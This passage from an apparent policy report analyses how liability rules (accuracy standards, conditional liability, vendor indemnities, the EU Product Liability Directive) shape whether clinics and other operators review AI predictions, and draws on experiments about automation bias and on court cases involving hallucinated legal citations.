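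A 98% standard reverses that choice. If the vendor sold the 97% tool, it would be liable. The clinic would then pay the full €2,500 per prediction, but the vendor would lose €600 of that to damages. If the vendor sells the 98% tool, the clinic is liable and pays €2,337.50, which leaves the vendor €2,267.50 after paying for the upgrade. The clinic reviews the predictions, and the value to society is €2,155 per prediction.

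The best fixed split produces the same value as the fault-based standard but leaves no room for error in estimating the cost of a review. Under the standard, the clinic reviews at any cost up to €175.

Obidzinski and Oytana prove that a vendor will meet a well-chosen accuracy standard exactly. If the vendor fell short, it would be liable for all the harm, and the clinic would never review predictions. The vendor would then want the accuracy that is best without review, which is at least as high as the standard, so it has no reason to fall short. Its only reward for exceeding the standard is a higher price, and a clinic that underrates improvements won't pay enough to make them worthwhile.

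The rule could also work when the clinic cannot tell how accurate the tool is, if a court can measure its accuracy after an injury. A vendor that secretly supplied the 97% tool to a clinic that reviews would save €70 per prediction but expect to pay €300 in damages.

But the standard does not correct the clinic's mistaken belief. With a 98% accurate tool, a review is worth €350 to society, but this clinic will spend no more than €175 on one. Obidzinski and Oytana say that the rule generally achieves the best possible outcome, but it does not when the cost of a review falls between what the review is worth and what a biased clinic thinks it is worth. The standard also does not stop the vendor from overcharging a clinic that overrates the tool.

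### When a higher standard stops review

Suppose a review costs €180 instead of €100. The clinic skips it under a 98% standard. Under a 97% standard, the clinic expects more errors, so its cut-off rises to €262.50 and it reviews.

| Standard | Does the clinic review? | Patients treated per 1,000 favourable predictions | Patients injured | Value to society per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Yes | 500 | 15 | €2,072.50 |
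| 98% | No | 1,000 | 20 | €2,030 |

The lower standard is better here, and it also leads to fewer patient injuries. Review halves injuries here, so a higher standard that ends review reduces them only if it cuts the error rate by more than half.

Obidzinski and Oytana describe a similar trade-off in general terms. A high standard saves the cost of review and lets the operator earn more from risky decisions, but it makes the tool more expensive to build and may raise or lower the expected harm. If the upgrade cost €20 instead of €70, the 98% standard would be worth €2,080 per prediction, making it the better choice on this measure despite the extra injuries.

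A standard can also be so high that the vendor ignores it. Suppose a 99.5% accurate tool would cost €600 more per prediction than the 97% accurate one, and a review again costs €100.

| Standard | Tool supplied | Who pays for injuries? | Does the clinic review? | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 97% | Clinic | Yes | €2,112.50 |
| 98% | 98% | Clinic | Yes | €2,155 |
| 99.5% | 98% | Vendor | No | €2,030 |

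The vendor would keep €1,850 per prediction by meeting the 99.5% standard, but €2,030 by selling the 98% tool and paying for the injuries. The clinic expects the vendor to sell the 98% tool and pay, so it has no reason to review the predictions. A regulator that requires too much accuracy therefore unintentionally creates vendor liability.

### What the court would have to know

To set the right standard, regulators need to know how much each further investment improves accuracy, what it costs and what that improvement is worth. Vendors probably know more about this than regulators do. Obidzinski and Oytana suggested in 2022 that the best fixed split might take less information to find, since it depends only on what makes the operator review. That seems optimistic, because the best split also depends on the tool's accuracy and the operator's bias.

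The vendor also has to know what the standard is. In a field that changes quickly, lawmakers may be able to state it only in broad terms, and the vendor then has to guess how a court will interpret those terms.

Someone then has to establish whether the vendor complied. Obidzinski and Oytana point out that even the creators of a deep learning system may be unable to tell how it weighs its inputs. A wrong prediction might come from careless development, biased training data supplied by someone else, or misuse by the operator. When courts make mistakes about negligence, they usually cause too much precaution, which here means that vendors make the tool more accurate than is worthwhile. Courts could avoid some of these mistakes by testing the tool on cases with known answers rather than examining how the vendor built it. The injury that led to the lawsuit is weak evidence that the vendor fell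 short, because a tool that meets a 98% accuracy standard still gets two in every 100 predictions wrong.

In 2025, Obidzinski and Oytana raised another objection, which would hold even if courts were better. A standard sets a minimum, so it cannot stop a vendor from making a tool too accurate. The clinic in the earlier example thinks a 95% accurate tool is 96% accurate and a 98% accurate one is 99.9% accurate. If nobody reviews, the improvement from 95% to 98% is worth €600 per prediction to society, but a fully liable clinic would pay €780 for it. A vendor that could make the improvement for €700 would do so even under a 95% standard.

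### Making protection depend on review

Unlike an accuracy standard, which applies to the vendor, conditional liability depends on what the operator does. The vendor pays for an injury only if the operator reviewed the prediction, and otherwise the operator pays. De Chiara and colleagues analyse this rule in their model of hallucinations. It requires proof that a review took place, so it is better suited to checking than to judgment that can't be observed.

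In their earlier example, much depends on what else the clinic can prove. The clinic earns €4,000 from a treatment. An injury causes €20,000 of harm and costs the clinic €4,000 in reputation. A €200 review exposes four out of five hallucinations. At ρ = 0.8, the tool makes 660 favourable predictions per 1,000 patients.

Suppose a court can establish whether the clinic reviewed a prediction and what the review found. The clinic loses its protection if it finds a hallucination and treats anyway, so it refuses those treatments. It would spend up to €570 on a review, compared with €388 under operator liability. The extra €182 is what the clinic saves because the vendor now pays for the six injuries that its reviews miss.

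If a court can establish only that a review took place, the clinic still reviews all 660 predictions and finds 80 hallucinations, but it treats those 80 patients too. It does so because each treatment is worth €2,800 to the clinic after allowing for the reputational risk, and the vendor pays for the injuries.

| Rule | Range of ρ with review | Accuracy (φ) over that range | Patients treated at ρ = 0.8 | Patients injured at ρ = 0.8 |
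|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator liability | 0.14 to 0.89 | 57% to 95% | 580 | 6 |
| Vendor liability | None | None | 660 | 30 |
| Conditional, finding provable | 0 to 0.93 | 50% to 96% | 580 | 6 |
| Conditional, finding not provable | 0 to 0.95 | 50% to 98% | 660 | 30 |

The last row has the most review, but it ties with vendor liability for the most injuries. In that row, the clinic reviews even a tool that always hallucinates, and it treats every patient the tool calls safe.

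When nobody can prove the finding, the clinic reviews as long as

k ≤ Hb(1 − ρ)/[1 + ρ(1 − 2b)]

The right-hand side is the expected damages from acting on a favourable prediction, about €909 at ρ = 0.8. The probability that a review exposes a hallucination, m, no longer appears, so a review that almost never found one would protect the clinic just as well as an effective one.

De Chiara and colleagues conclude in their Remark 4 that conditional liability leads to excessive review and can lead to too much or too little risk-taking. The last row of the table shows a case of too much risk-taking. The clinic can take too little risk when the finding is provable and the tool is fairly good. At ρ = 0.91, reviewing the favourable predictions for 1,000 patients costs €136,400 but is worth only €115,200 to society. The clinic reviews them anyway and turns away 36 patients, although the treatment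 would not have injured about 25 of them.

### Does the rule make up for this by improving the tool?

Conditional liability gives the vendor some reason to improve the tool, because the vendor pays for injuries that occur after a review. De Chiara and colleagues again assume that the clinic cannot see the vendor's investment in the tool. Their equations give the following values to society, in millions of euros per 1,000 patients.

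| Baseline ρ | Operator liability | Vendor liability | Conditional, finding provable | Conditional, finding not provable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.99 | 1.19 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 2.04 | 2.19 | 2.10 | 2.05 |

If the finding can be proved, conditional liability beats operator liability at both baselines. The clinic reviews and acts on what it finds, and the vendor invests a little because it pays for the hallucinations the clinic misses. If the finding can't be proved, conditional liability has the same effect as vendor liability but also wastes money on reviews, about €136,000 at the higher baseline.

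Proposition 4 in the paper gives four conditions that must all hold for operator liability to still do better than both alternatives when a court can verify that a review took place. Review must be worthwhile for society, the baseline accuracy must lie in the range where a fully liable operator reviews, the operator's reputational concerns must be minor, and it must be impossible to prove what the review found. In the table, the baseline of 0.5 without a provable finding is such a case.

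Vendor liability is still best once the baseline is good enough. Under conditional liability, an operator that no longer finds review worth its cost pays for every injury, so the vendor has no reason to invest.

De Chiara and colleagues warn that some of the four conditions may be easy to meet, even though they look restrictive. An operator with little reputation at stake would have to prove both that it reviewed the AI's prediction and that it found nothing wrong, and litigating this could be unreasonably expensive.

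### Paying for the act of review

The provable version has a further problem. The model treats m as fixed by the operator's ability, but a real clinic can choose how hard to look. At ρ = 0.8, the clinic loses a treatment worth €2,800 each time it catches a hallucination. If it switched to a check that cost the same but caught only one hallucination in ten, it would earn €196,000 more per 1,000 patients and injure 27 of them instead of six. Its records would accurately show that it reviewed every prediction and rarely found a problem.

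The same thing happens with safer treatments. De Chiara and colleagues show that when the risk is low enough for treatment to be worthwhile without any prediction, an operator may review only to shift liability to the vendor. The review is then a waste, because no finding would change the operator's decision. They add that this is more likely when the check is poor, because it is less likely to find something that removes the operator's protection. If treatment would injure one patient in ten, with the other figures unchanged and ρ = 0.8, the clinic would pay up to €49 for a check that catches 80% of hallucinations and up to €220 for one that catches 10%.

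Rewarding judgment in this way would work no better. In the running case with a 99% accurate tool, if a court accepted an opened file as proof that the clinician had used her judgment, opening the file would save the clinic €400 in expected damages per favourable prediction. The clinic would therefore pay up to €400 to have her open it. Once she had, the clinic would owe nothing for an injury, and she would have no financial reason to refuse the treatment. Under operator liability, the clinic would spend only €175, but it would act on her conclusion.

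Conditional liability works much better when the operator has a lot of reputation to lose. If an injury costs the clinic €20,000 in reputation, treating a patient after finding a hallucination loses it €2,000 on average. The clinic therefore wants to find hallucinations and will act on them even if no one can prove what it found. This makes the rule safest with operators whose reputation already gives them a strong reason to take their reviews seriously.

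### Indemnities with conditions attached

Some vendors already offer conditional protection by contract. Microsoft gives business customers an indemnity, a promise to cover their losses, if a third party sues them for copyright infringement over the output of Microsoft's AI products. The harm is quite different from a patient's injury, but this promise could also make customers careless.

According to the announcement quoted by InfoQ (2023), Microsoft will defend the customer and pay any adverse judgment or settlement if the customer used the products' built-in guardrails and content filters. JD Supra's *Microsoft Publishes First Responsible AI Transparency Report* quotes a further condition, that the customer must not deliberately try to generate infringing content. TechTarget's *Microsoft Copilot Copyright Commitment explained* says the promise doesn't cover trademark claims.

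Customers who build their own products on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service must do more to keep their cover, and Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists the requirements. Since December 2023, their product has had to include a metaprompt, a standing instruction to the model to avoid copyright infringement in its output. They must also have put the product through an evaluation.

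These conditions mostly concern how the customer sets up the system. A metaprompt, an active filter and an evaluation all leave evidence that Microsoft can ask for in a dispute. None of them requires a person to check an output before using it. A customer that has met the conditions has little financial reason to look for copied passages, except to protect its reputation and avoid claims that the promise doesn't cover.

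De Chiara and colleagues suggest that their model also fits copyright, where users would have to discard an output if they found protected material in it. They say Microsoft's promise can attract customers and commit the company to investing more in avoiding infringement. This is the usual benefit of vendor liability, and it doesn't depend on anyone reviewing the output.

The set-up conditions avoid the main weakness of conditional liability. A filter acts on every output even if the customer is inattentive, so a customer that switches it on only to keep its cover still gets most of the benefit. Similarly, a clinic's vendor could promise to pay for injuries only if the clinic had kept drug-interaction warnings switched on, installed updates and tested the tool on its own patients' records. These terms might well prevent some injuries, but they would give the clinician no reason to think about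 each patient.

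## Do people review less when less is at stake for them?

The models predict that an operator reviews less when she pays for less of the harm, when the AI is more accurate and when a review costs more. No experiment appears to have tested the first prediction directly, by changing who is liable for an AI's errors and measuring how often people check its output.

The closest work on liability rules is about jurors. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), participants read scenarios in which someone is harmed and say whether the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the AI's user and the AI system are each at fault. They then learn that an AI system is not a legal person and divide the fault among the other three. The experiment also compares rules for turning fault into damages. Its results could help an operator predict what she would have to pay, but they don't show whether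 the prospect of paying would make her check more. The evidence on stakes therefore comes from experiments with accountability, bonuses and warnings.

### Accountability and pay

Psychologists studied accountability in the 1990s, using automated aids far simpler than today's AI. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tried to reduce automation bias in two groups of people through social accountability, the expectation of having to answer to others for what they do. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), cited in a thesis by Wilkins, found that accountability improved performance.

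Professional pilots were harder to influence. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly scenarios in which they could miss a problem the automation had not flagged, or follow the automation when it was wrong. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. Nobody in these studies paid damages, so the studies are better evidence about reputation and conscience than about liability.

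Later experiments used money. *When Thinking Pays Off* starts from a model in which a person either accepts an AI's answer or works out her own. She accepts if

AI's accuracy ≥ her own accuracy − cost of effort / (gain if right + loss if wrong)

Suppose an operator knows how accurate she and the AI each are, and would give up 1 penny to avoid working out an answer herself. If being right leaves her 10 pence better off than being wrong, she will accept an AI that is up to 10 percentage points less accurate than she is. If it leaves her only 2 pence better off, she will accept one that is up to 50 points less accurate.

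The researchers recruited 180 participants in the United States online. Participants had five minutes to identify the objects in 30 distorted images. For each image, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and either accepted the answer or chose from 16 categories themselves. The researchers paid three groups of 60 in different ways, but the maximum pay was the same for everyone.

| Group | Pay for a correct answer | Extra pay for a correct answer of one's own | AI answers accepted | Accuracy |
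|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 6p | None | 51% | 64.3% |
| Fixed bonus | 3p | 3p | 13% | 63.2% |
| Targeted bonus | 3p | 6p, only when the AI was unsure | 20% | 65.3% |

The bonuses had a very large effect on acceptance, but their effect on accuracy is doubtful. The paper reports both changes in accuracy as highly significant, but each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and with 60 people per group, a difference that small would normally be indistinguishable from chance. The same caution applies to the paper's most encouraging result, that the targeted bonus raised accuracy from 50% to 57% on images where people usually do better than the AI.

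These bonuses are also a poor match for a larger liability share, because they paid people for answering independently and halved the reward for accepting a correct AI answer. They are more like conditional liability, which also rewards the act of review, and the experiment produced the kind of empty review that such a rule encourages. In the fixed-bonus group, participants chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% in the group with no bonus. Some of those matches must have been honest agreement, but several participants wrote that they had chosen to solve images to collect the bonus, even when they agreed with the AI.

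A bonus for correct answers, however people reach them, is closer to a share of the liability, and studies of such bonuses conflict. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) found that people followed wrong AI advice less often when a correct answer earned them more. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested a bonus for correct ratings on people who rated material with an AI's help. Some saw only the search results and evidence the AI had gathered, while others also saw its reasoning and verdict. The bonus did not significantly raise their overall accuracy, and it did not appear to make them less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong.

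### More effort, worse results

Higher stakes can even increase reliance on a faulty AI. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked people to diagnose a made-up bone disease from X-rays of imaginary creatures. They diagnosed 40 X-rays alone, then the same 40 with advice from an AI that was correct on 28. The analysis covers 52 people.

For 24 participants, the disease was mild and the bonus was £1.50, which shrank if their accuracy fell below 75%. For the other 28, the disease was life-threatening and the bonus was £4.50, which shrank if their accuracy fell below 90% and disappeared at 75%. Someone who copied the AI every time would have scored 70%, enough for part of the small bonus but none of the large one. The high-stakes group therefore had a stronger reason to look for the AI's errors.

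The high-stakes group spent longer on each diagnosis when it had the AI's advice, as the theory predicts. But its diagnoses were no more accurate, and it followed wrong advice more often. When participants had been right alone and the AI then gave the wrong diagnosis, the typical participant kept the right answer 33% of the time in the high-stakes group and 42% in the low-stakes group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

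Johnson suggests that people who found the task hard could not confirm their own judgment and deferred to the AI under pressure. In the models' terms, they put in more effort but had little ability to find errors. A clinic whose staff cannot tell a good prediction from a bad one would respond the same way to a larger share of the liability.

The experiment was small, and its participants were not medical experts. Their bonus depended on the whole set of diagnoses, while liability applies to each diagnosis separately. The difference in stakes may not have felt large to them, because the typical participant in both groups gave the task the top score for importance.

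The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues is another indirect test. Participants with only one available action felt the least responsible and decided the fastest. But people can decide quickly when they have only one option, so this speed is weak evidence that feeling less responsible makes people think less.

These experiments make it fairly likely that personal stakes affect effort, but much less likely that higher stakes reliably lead people to catch more errors. Most of them used an AI that was often wrong, so they are weak evidence about a tool that is right 99% of the time, where a reviewer may go weeks without finding a mistake.

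### Recruiters with a better AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua reports a field experiment in which he hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job and choose candidates by mathematical ability. The applications were based on an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he could check the accuracy of every choice against a real score. The recruiters had an incentive to choose well.

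Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter a perfect AI, a good AI, a worse AI or none, and told them which kind they had. He recorded how long they spent on each application and which information they uncovered. Recruiters with the worse AI spent more time and effort than those with a better AI, were less likely to automatically pick the candidate the AI recommended, and judged the applications more accurately.

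His model shows how this can happen. A recruiter can make an effort C to be certain of the right decision, or rely on the AI with no effort. If being right is worth 1 to her and C is 0.1, she makes the effort only when the AI's recommendation is less than 90% likely to be right. If the AI is always 89% likely to be right, she checks every candidate and makes no mistakes, but if it is always 91% likely to be right, she never checks and 9% of her decisions are wrong. Injuries jump in the same way when a more accurate tool leads the clinician to stop reviewing. Real recruiters still make mistakes when they try harder, but Dell'Acqua notes that the trade-off remains if effort only improves their accuracy.

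The field experiment supports the prediction about accuracy better than any of the bonus experiments supports the one about stakes. Its participants were professional recruiters who knew what kind of AI they had, so they are less likely to have simply misjudged its quality. Popular accounts, however, claim more than Dell'Acqua does. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which reports that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". Dell'Acqua's summary of his findings compares only recruiters with better and worse AI.

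Dell'Acqua's study used AI that predates the systems of 2025 and 2026, but a recent experiment found a similar response. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people given AI predictions in an online fact-checking task made less effort when the AI was confident. The AI's apparent accuracy varied from one prediction to the next, whereas Dell'Acqua varied it between recruiters. People may therefore adjust their effort case by case, which supports the earlier suggestion that a tool should flag the predictions it is least sure of.

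Neither result shows that people put in too little effort, since less effort can be the right response to a better tool. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study lost accuracy, but whether that loss outweighed the time they saved depends on how much a good hire is worth to the employer.

### When checking is hard work

Vasconcelos and colleagues provide the main evidence on how the effort of reviewing affects whether people do it. Researchers had hoped that people would catch more of an AI's errors if it explained its answers, but earlier studies had found that explanations made no difference. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of reading an explanation against what it saves them, so an explanation helps only when it makes checking easier.

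The researchers separately varied how hard the task was and how hard the explanations were to understand. When the task was harder, checking an answer without an explanation took more work. People then used the explanations and followed wrong answers less often than people who saw only the AI's predictions. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and followed wrong answers more often. So people checked less when checking took more effort, and explanations were more useful as a shortcut when the task was harder.

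They also measured how much money people would give up to avoid effort, by having them choose between earning more for a harder version of a task and less for an easier one. Participants gave up money to have an AI's help on a harder task, or to have an AI whose explanations were easier to understand. A clinic could use the same method to estimate k, which is assumed to be known in the models. It might ask clinicians how much payment they would accept to review a file in full, and how much less if the tool set out the relevant test results.

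These experiments predate 2025, and the AI systems that people now check produce much longer and more varied output. The more recent *When Thinking Pays Off* adds some evidence that extra effort is tiring and slows people down even in a simple task. The group with the targeted bonus reported a heavier mental load and finished 23.6 images on average, compared with 25.4 for the group with no bonus. A clinic that pays for more careful review should expect its staff to see fewer patients.

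Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is "at least, in part, a strategic choice". That fits the theory, but their participants always had something to gain from being right. The theory predicts that making review easier has no effect if the vendor pays for all the harm and the operator loses nothing else, and the study did not test that case.

### Lawyers who pay for their own mistakes

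A theory based on liability does not easily explain why some US lawyers file invented citations. A lawyer is responsible for the accuracy of what she files, whatever tool produced it, and courts can fine her for invented citations. In the models' terms, she bears close to full operator liability, and she can check a citation by looking up the case.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-generated errors in legal filings. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 decisions in the database in late December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported 2,334 by 23 November 2026. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin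 attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools.

The total overstates how often lawyers fail to check because it includes people who represent themselves. A Stanford CIS analysis of the American cases leaves those people out. But the total also misses every invented citation that no court noticed. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI and check properly, so the database can't be used to calculate how often they fail to check. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

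If a tool invents half as many citations, the number of bad filings can fall even if lawyers check less. The recent fall in bad filings therefore doesn't show that lawyers have become more careful.

Skipping the check could be a rational gamble if the penalty is small. Suppose that reading the cited cases takes a lawyer an hour, which is worth $300 to her. If the penalty is a $1,000 fine, she saves money on average by skipping unless the chance of a penalty is above 30%. But penalties can be much larger. KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. For a penalty that large, a 0.3% chance is enough to justify the hour. The risk of error is higher than that even with specialist tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination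 rates of 17% to 33% in AI legal research tools that draw on real documents. Those tools may have improved since, and not every hallucination is an invented case, but a lawyer who knew these figures and feared a large penalty would check.

Mistaken trust explains some cases better. In May 2026 a judge in Louisiana found seven quotations in a lawyer's brief that were invented or misrepresented. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a law clerk had caught other invented quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct the errors and filed the new version without reviewing it. According to the court, he believed the output was accurate. He paid $1,000 and had to take a three-hour course.

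If he did believe that, his case fits the version of the model with overestimation bias, in which even full liability may not be enough to make the operator review. But a lawyer who faces sanctions has a strong reason to say he made an honest mistake. Time pressure also appears in Charlotin's database, and it makes a review more burdensome. A rushed lawyer may also think that the tool is probably right and that any fine will be small.

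Pilots have more at stake than any lawyer because their own lives depend on noticing faults. In 2021 the automatic engine-power control malfunctioned on Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, and the pilots failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes before a fatal dive. Harvard's JOLT Digest attributes this to trust in a reliable system and to the decline in attention that comes with passive monitoring. Watching an autopilot differs from reviewing predictions, but more liability could hardly have made these pilots more attentive. Sterz and colleagues treat such lapses as a failure of self-control, which they distinguish from a lack of good intentions. If overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, a good reason to pay attention may not keep that person attentive.

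### Experts who use a good AI too little

People also make the opposite mistake of relying on AI too little. In a 2023 experiment with professional radiologists, Nikhil Agarwal and co-authors found that AI predictions did not consistently improve diagnoses, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own reading of the image. In the 2026 fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues again found that people responded too little to AI predictions. They attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in their own information.

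Dell'Acqua's experienced recruiters had a similar problem. His main result came largely from them, because they improved on the worse AI's advice by thinking for themselves. But thinking for themselves hurt those who had the perfect AI, even though they knew it was perfect. With higher-quality AI, experienced recruiters performed worse than inexperienced ones.

The basic model does not allow for this, because its operator never spends effort replacing a right answer with a wrong one. Distrust of the tool does not fully explain it either, because the overconfidence that Agarwal and colleagues describe is a person's mistake about her own ability. She may think her reviews catch 80% of the tool's errors when they catch 20% and introduce new ones.

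A larger share of liability would give the operator a stronger motive to rely on her own judgment. That helps patients if she is better than the tool at the cases she reviews, but may leave them worse off if she isn't. The bonuses in *When Thinking Pays Off* made participants less likely to accept the AI's answer even on images where the AI usually did better than people. Participants accepted it 73% of the time without a bonus, 52% with the targeted bonus and 30% with the fixed one. Accuracy on those images did not fall, perhaps because many participants copied the AI's answer anyway.

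People can also rely too little on an AI's predictions and still check them too little. Participants in the 2026 fact-checking experiment underweighted the AI's predictions, yet made less effort when the AI was confident. A regulator therefore could not conclude that an operator was reviewing predictions carefully just because she sometimes overrode the tool.

### How to tell calculation from mistaken trust

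Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans. The study attributed 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance to automation bias. This figure does not distinguish clinicians who trusted the AI too much from those who thought another look at the scan was not worth the time.

An experiment could separate the effect of stakes from the effect of beliefs about accuracy by changing the stakes while holding those beliefs fixed. In the running case, the tool is right 99% of the time and a review costs €100. We can predict the results by comparing operators who know the true accuracy with operators who believe it is 99.5%.

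| Belief about accuracy | Vendor pays for all the harm | Operator pays for all the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% (mistaken) | Skips | Skips (would pay up to €87.50) |
| 99% (correct) | Skips | Reviews (would pay up to €175) |

Changing only the stakes, or only people's beliefs about how good the AI is, may not change how much they review. So a study that raised the stakes and found no change would not show that people ignore stakes. The bonus in *Human-AI Complementarity* may have failed because it was too small, or because the raters thought the AI was better than it was.

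The researchers would first have to tell participants how accurate the AI is, show them its record, and pay them for correctly estimating how many of its next 100 predictions will be wrong. They would then randomly assign the share of any loss each participant must pay and ask for the estimates again, because people with more at stake may study the record more closely and revise their estimates. If review rises with the share while the estimates stay the same, participants are weighing the effort of review against what they could lose. To measure the effect of mistaken trust in the AI, the researchers would give everyone the same share, above zero, and tell only some participants the true accuracy. If review changes in neither comparison, inattention or habit is a better explanation, and shorter shifts might increase review more than greater liability or better information would.

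Existing studies cover parts of this design. Johnson changed the stakes and found similar levels of trust in the AI in both groups, so the high-stakes group seems to have spent longer because of the stakes. However, a trust questionnaire doesn't measure how accurate participants think the AI is. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) changed participants' beliefs about the AI instead. Participants read game show transcripts and tried to tell lies from truth with an AI's help. When they relied on a poor AI without knowing its quality, they did worse than they would have done alone. Their performance recovered once they learned its quality, so mistaken trust must have caused much of the problem. A good AI helped them whether or not they knew its quality.

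None of these experiments let one person's error harm somebody else while a third party paid, as happens under vendor liability. A new experiment could do this with small sums. Each time a participant accepted a wrong prediction, a charity would lose €10. The participant and another player, who stands in for the vendor, would then repay the charity, and the researchers would vary the participant's share from none of the loss to all of it. Before each decision, they would offer the participant a check of the prediction at a random price. The highest price she accepts is her cut-off, which the researchers could measure directly, without waiting for the AI to make a rare mistake.

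At a share of zero, a participant who cares only about money should refuse to pay for any check. Some would probably pay anyway, because they think it wrong to let the AI cause a loss they could prevent, or because they dislike making mistakes. The amount they pay would measure the part of d that comes from conscience. If the charity always gets its money back, participants might feel that nobody is harmed, so a second version should leave the loss uncompensated. Comparing the two would show whether people check less because they don't have to pay for the loss, or because they know somebody else will compensate the charity.

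## Who bears the harm under current law and contracts?

An experimenter can tell participants exactly what share of a loss they will pay, but a real clinic has to estimate its share. That share depends on how often injured patients claim, whether they claim against the clinic or the vendor, whether they succeed, and whether an insurer or the vendor then repays the clinic. A clinic that expects to pay for one injury in ten has a liability share (α) of 0.1. In the running case, where the tool is right 99% of the time and an injury costs €40,000, that clinic would spend at most €10 on a review.

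In the models, the vendor pays for any harm the operator doesn't pay for. In practice, the patient may get nothing from either the clinic or the vendor. The clinic then has as little financial reason to review predictions as it would if the vendor were liable, and the vendor doesn't pay for its tool's errors.

### What vendors owe under EU law

The European law closest to vendor liability is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers older ones.

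The new directive counts software as a product. Its recitals (European Union, 2024), which guide its interpretation, say that this includes cloud software and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. They treat a substantial update as a new release, so an older tool could come under the new rules when its vendor changes it enough.

Under the recitals, information such as the content of an e-book is not a product, so a vendor might argue that a wrong prediction is only information. That argument looks weak because, under the same recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution", but courts will have to settle it.

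The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. The recitals also exclude pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination. An injured patient can therefore use the directive, but a borrower who loses a loan because of a wrong prediction has to rely on other laws, which may put the claim against the bank instead of the vendor.

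An injured patient has to prove that the tool was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but she does not have to show that the vendor was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public has a right to expect.

One wrong prediction does not prove that a tool is defective. If a court decides that patients have a right to expect only 99% accuracy, a clinic that acts on 1,000 favourable predictions may injure ten patients with a tool that has no defect. This test for defects works much like the minimum accuracy standard in Obidzinski and Oytana's negligence rule for vendors. In their model, though, the clinic pays for the harm whenever the tool meets the standard, whereas in Europe it pays only if another rule makes it liable.

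The directive makes defects easier to prove. Courts must presume a defect if the vendor withholds relevant evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctions. They must also presume one if the technology's complexity makes a defect excessively difficult for a patient to prove, as long as she shows that a defect is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as an example of such complexity. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions.

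### If the clinician skipped the review

Suppose the tool was defective, but the clinician would have caught the error if she had opened the patient's file. Article 13 of the directive does not reduce the vendor's liability to the patient when a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage, so the vendor owes the patient the full €40,000 whether or not anyone reviewed the prediction.

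The vendor also cannot protect itself by telling clinicians to review every prediction. According to the recitals, a warning does not make a defective product safe, and vendors have to allow for some foreseeable misuse, such as a machine operator's lack of concentration. A patient could argue that skipped reviews are just as foreseeable, and that a tool is defective if it is safe only when someone reviews every prediction.

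The rule is different if the operator is also the victim, because a court may reduce or refuse compensation to an injured person whose own fault contributed to the damage. A driver who ignores the road and injures himself may therefore bear part of the loss. A pedestrian he injures can still recover full compensation from the manufacturer if a defect contributed to the injury.

Once the vendor has paid the patient, it may want to recover money from the clinic. The directive lets it claim against other "economic operators" liable for the same damage, a term that covers manufacturers, importers, distributors and similar businesses but not a clinic that merely uses the tool. However, the directive leaves national rules on contribution in place, so whether the vendor can recover from the clinic may depend on the country.

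National courts would probably make the clinic contribute only if it was at fault, for instance because the clinician should have reviewed the prediction. The vendor would then bear the loss unless it could prove that the clinic had skipped the review, as under conditional liability. The weakness would also be the same, since a clinic could protect itself with records of reviews that caught few errors.

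A clinic can also count as a manufacturer if it develops a tool for its own use, or if it substantially modifies a vendor's tool without the vendor's involvement and puts the result into service. A hospital that retrains a model on its own patients' records could meet the second condition. It would then face no-fault liability for defects in the modified tool, unless it could show that the damage came from a part it had not changed.

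National law still governs claims against an ordinary clinic. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove claims based on fault, including those against organisations that use AI. Bauer reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal from its work programme in February 2025 and that it has no successor. The EU has thus made it easier to claim against vendors but not against operators. If patients choose the easier claim, the operator's α will fall.

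### American professionals and their tools

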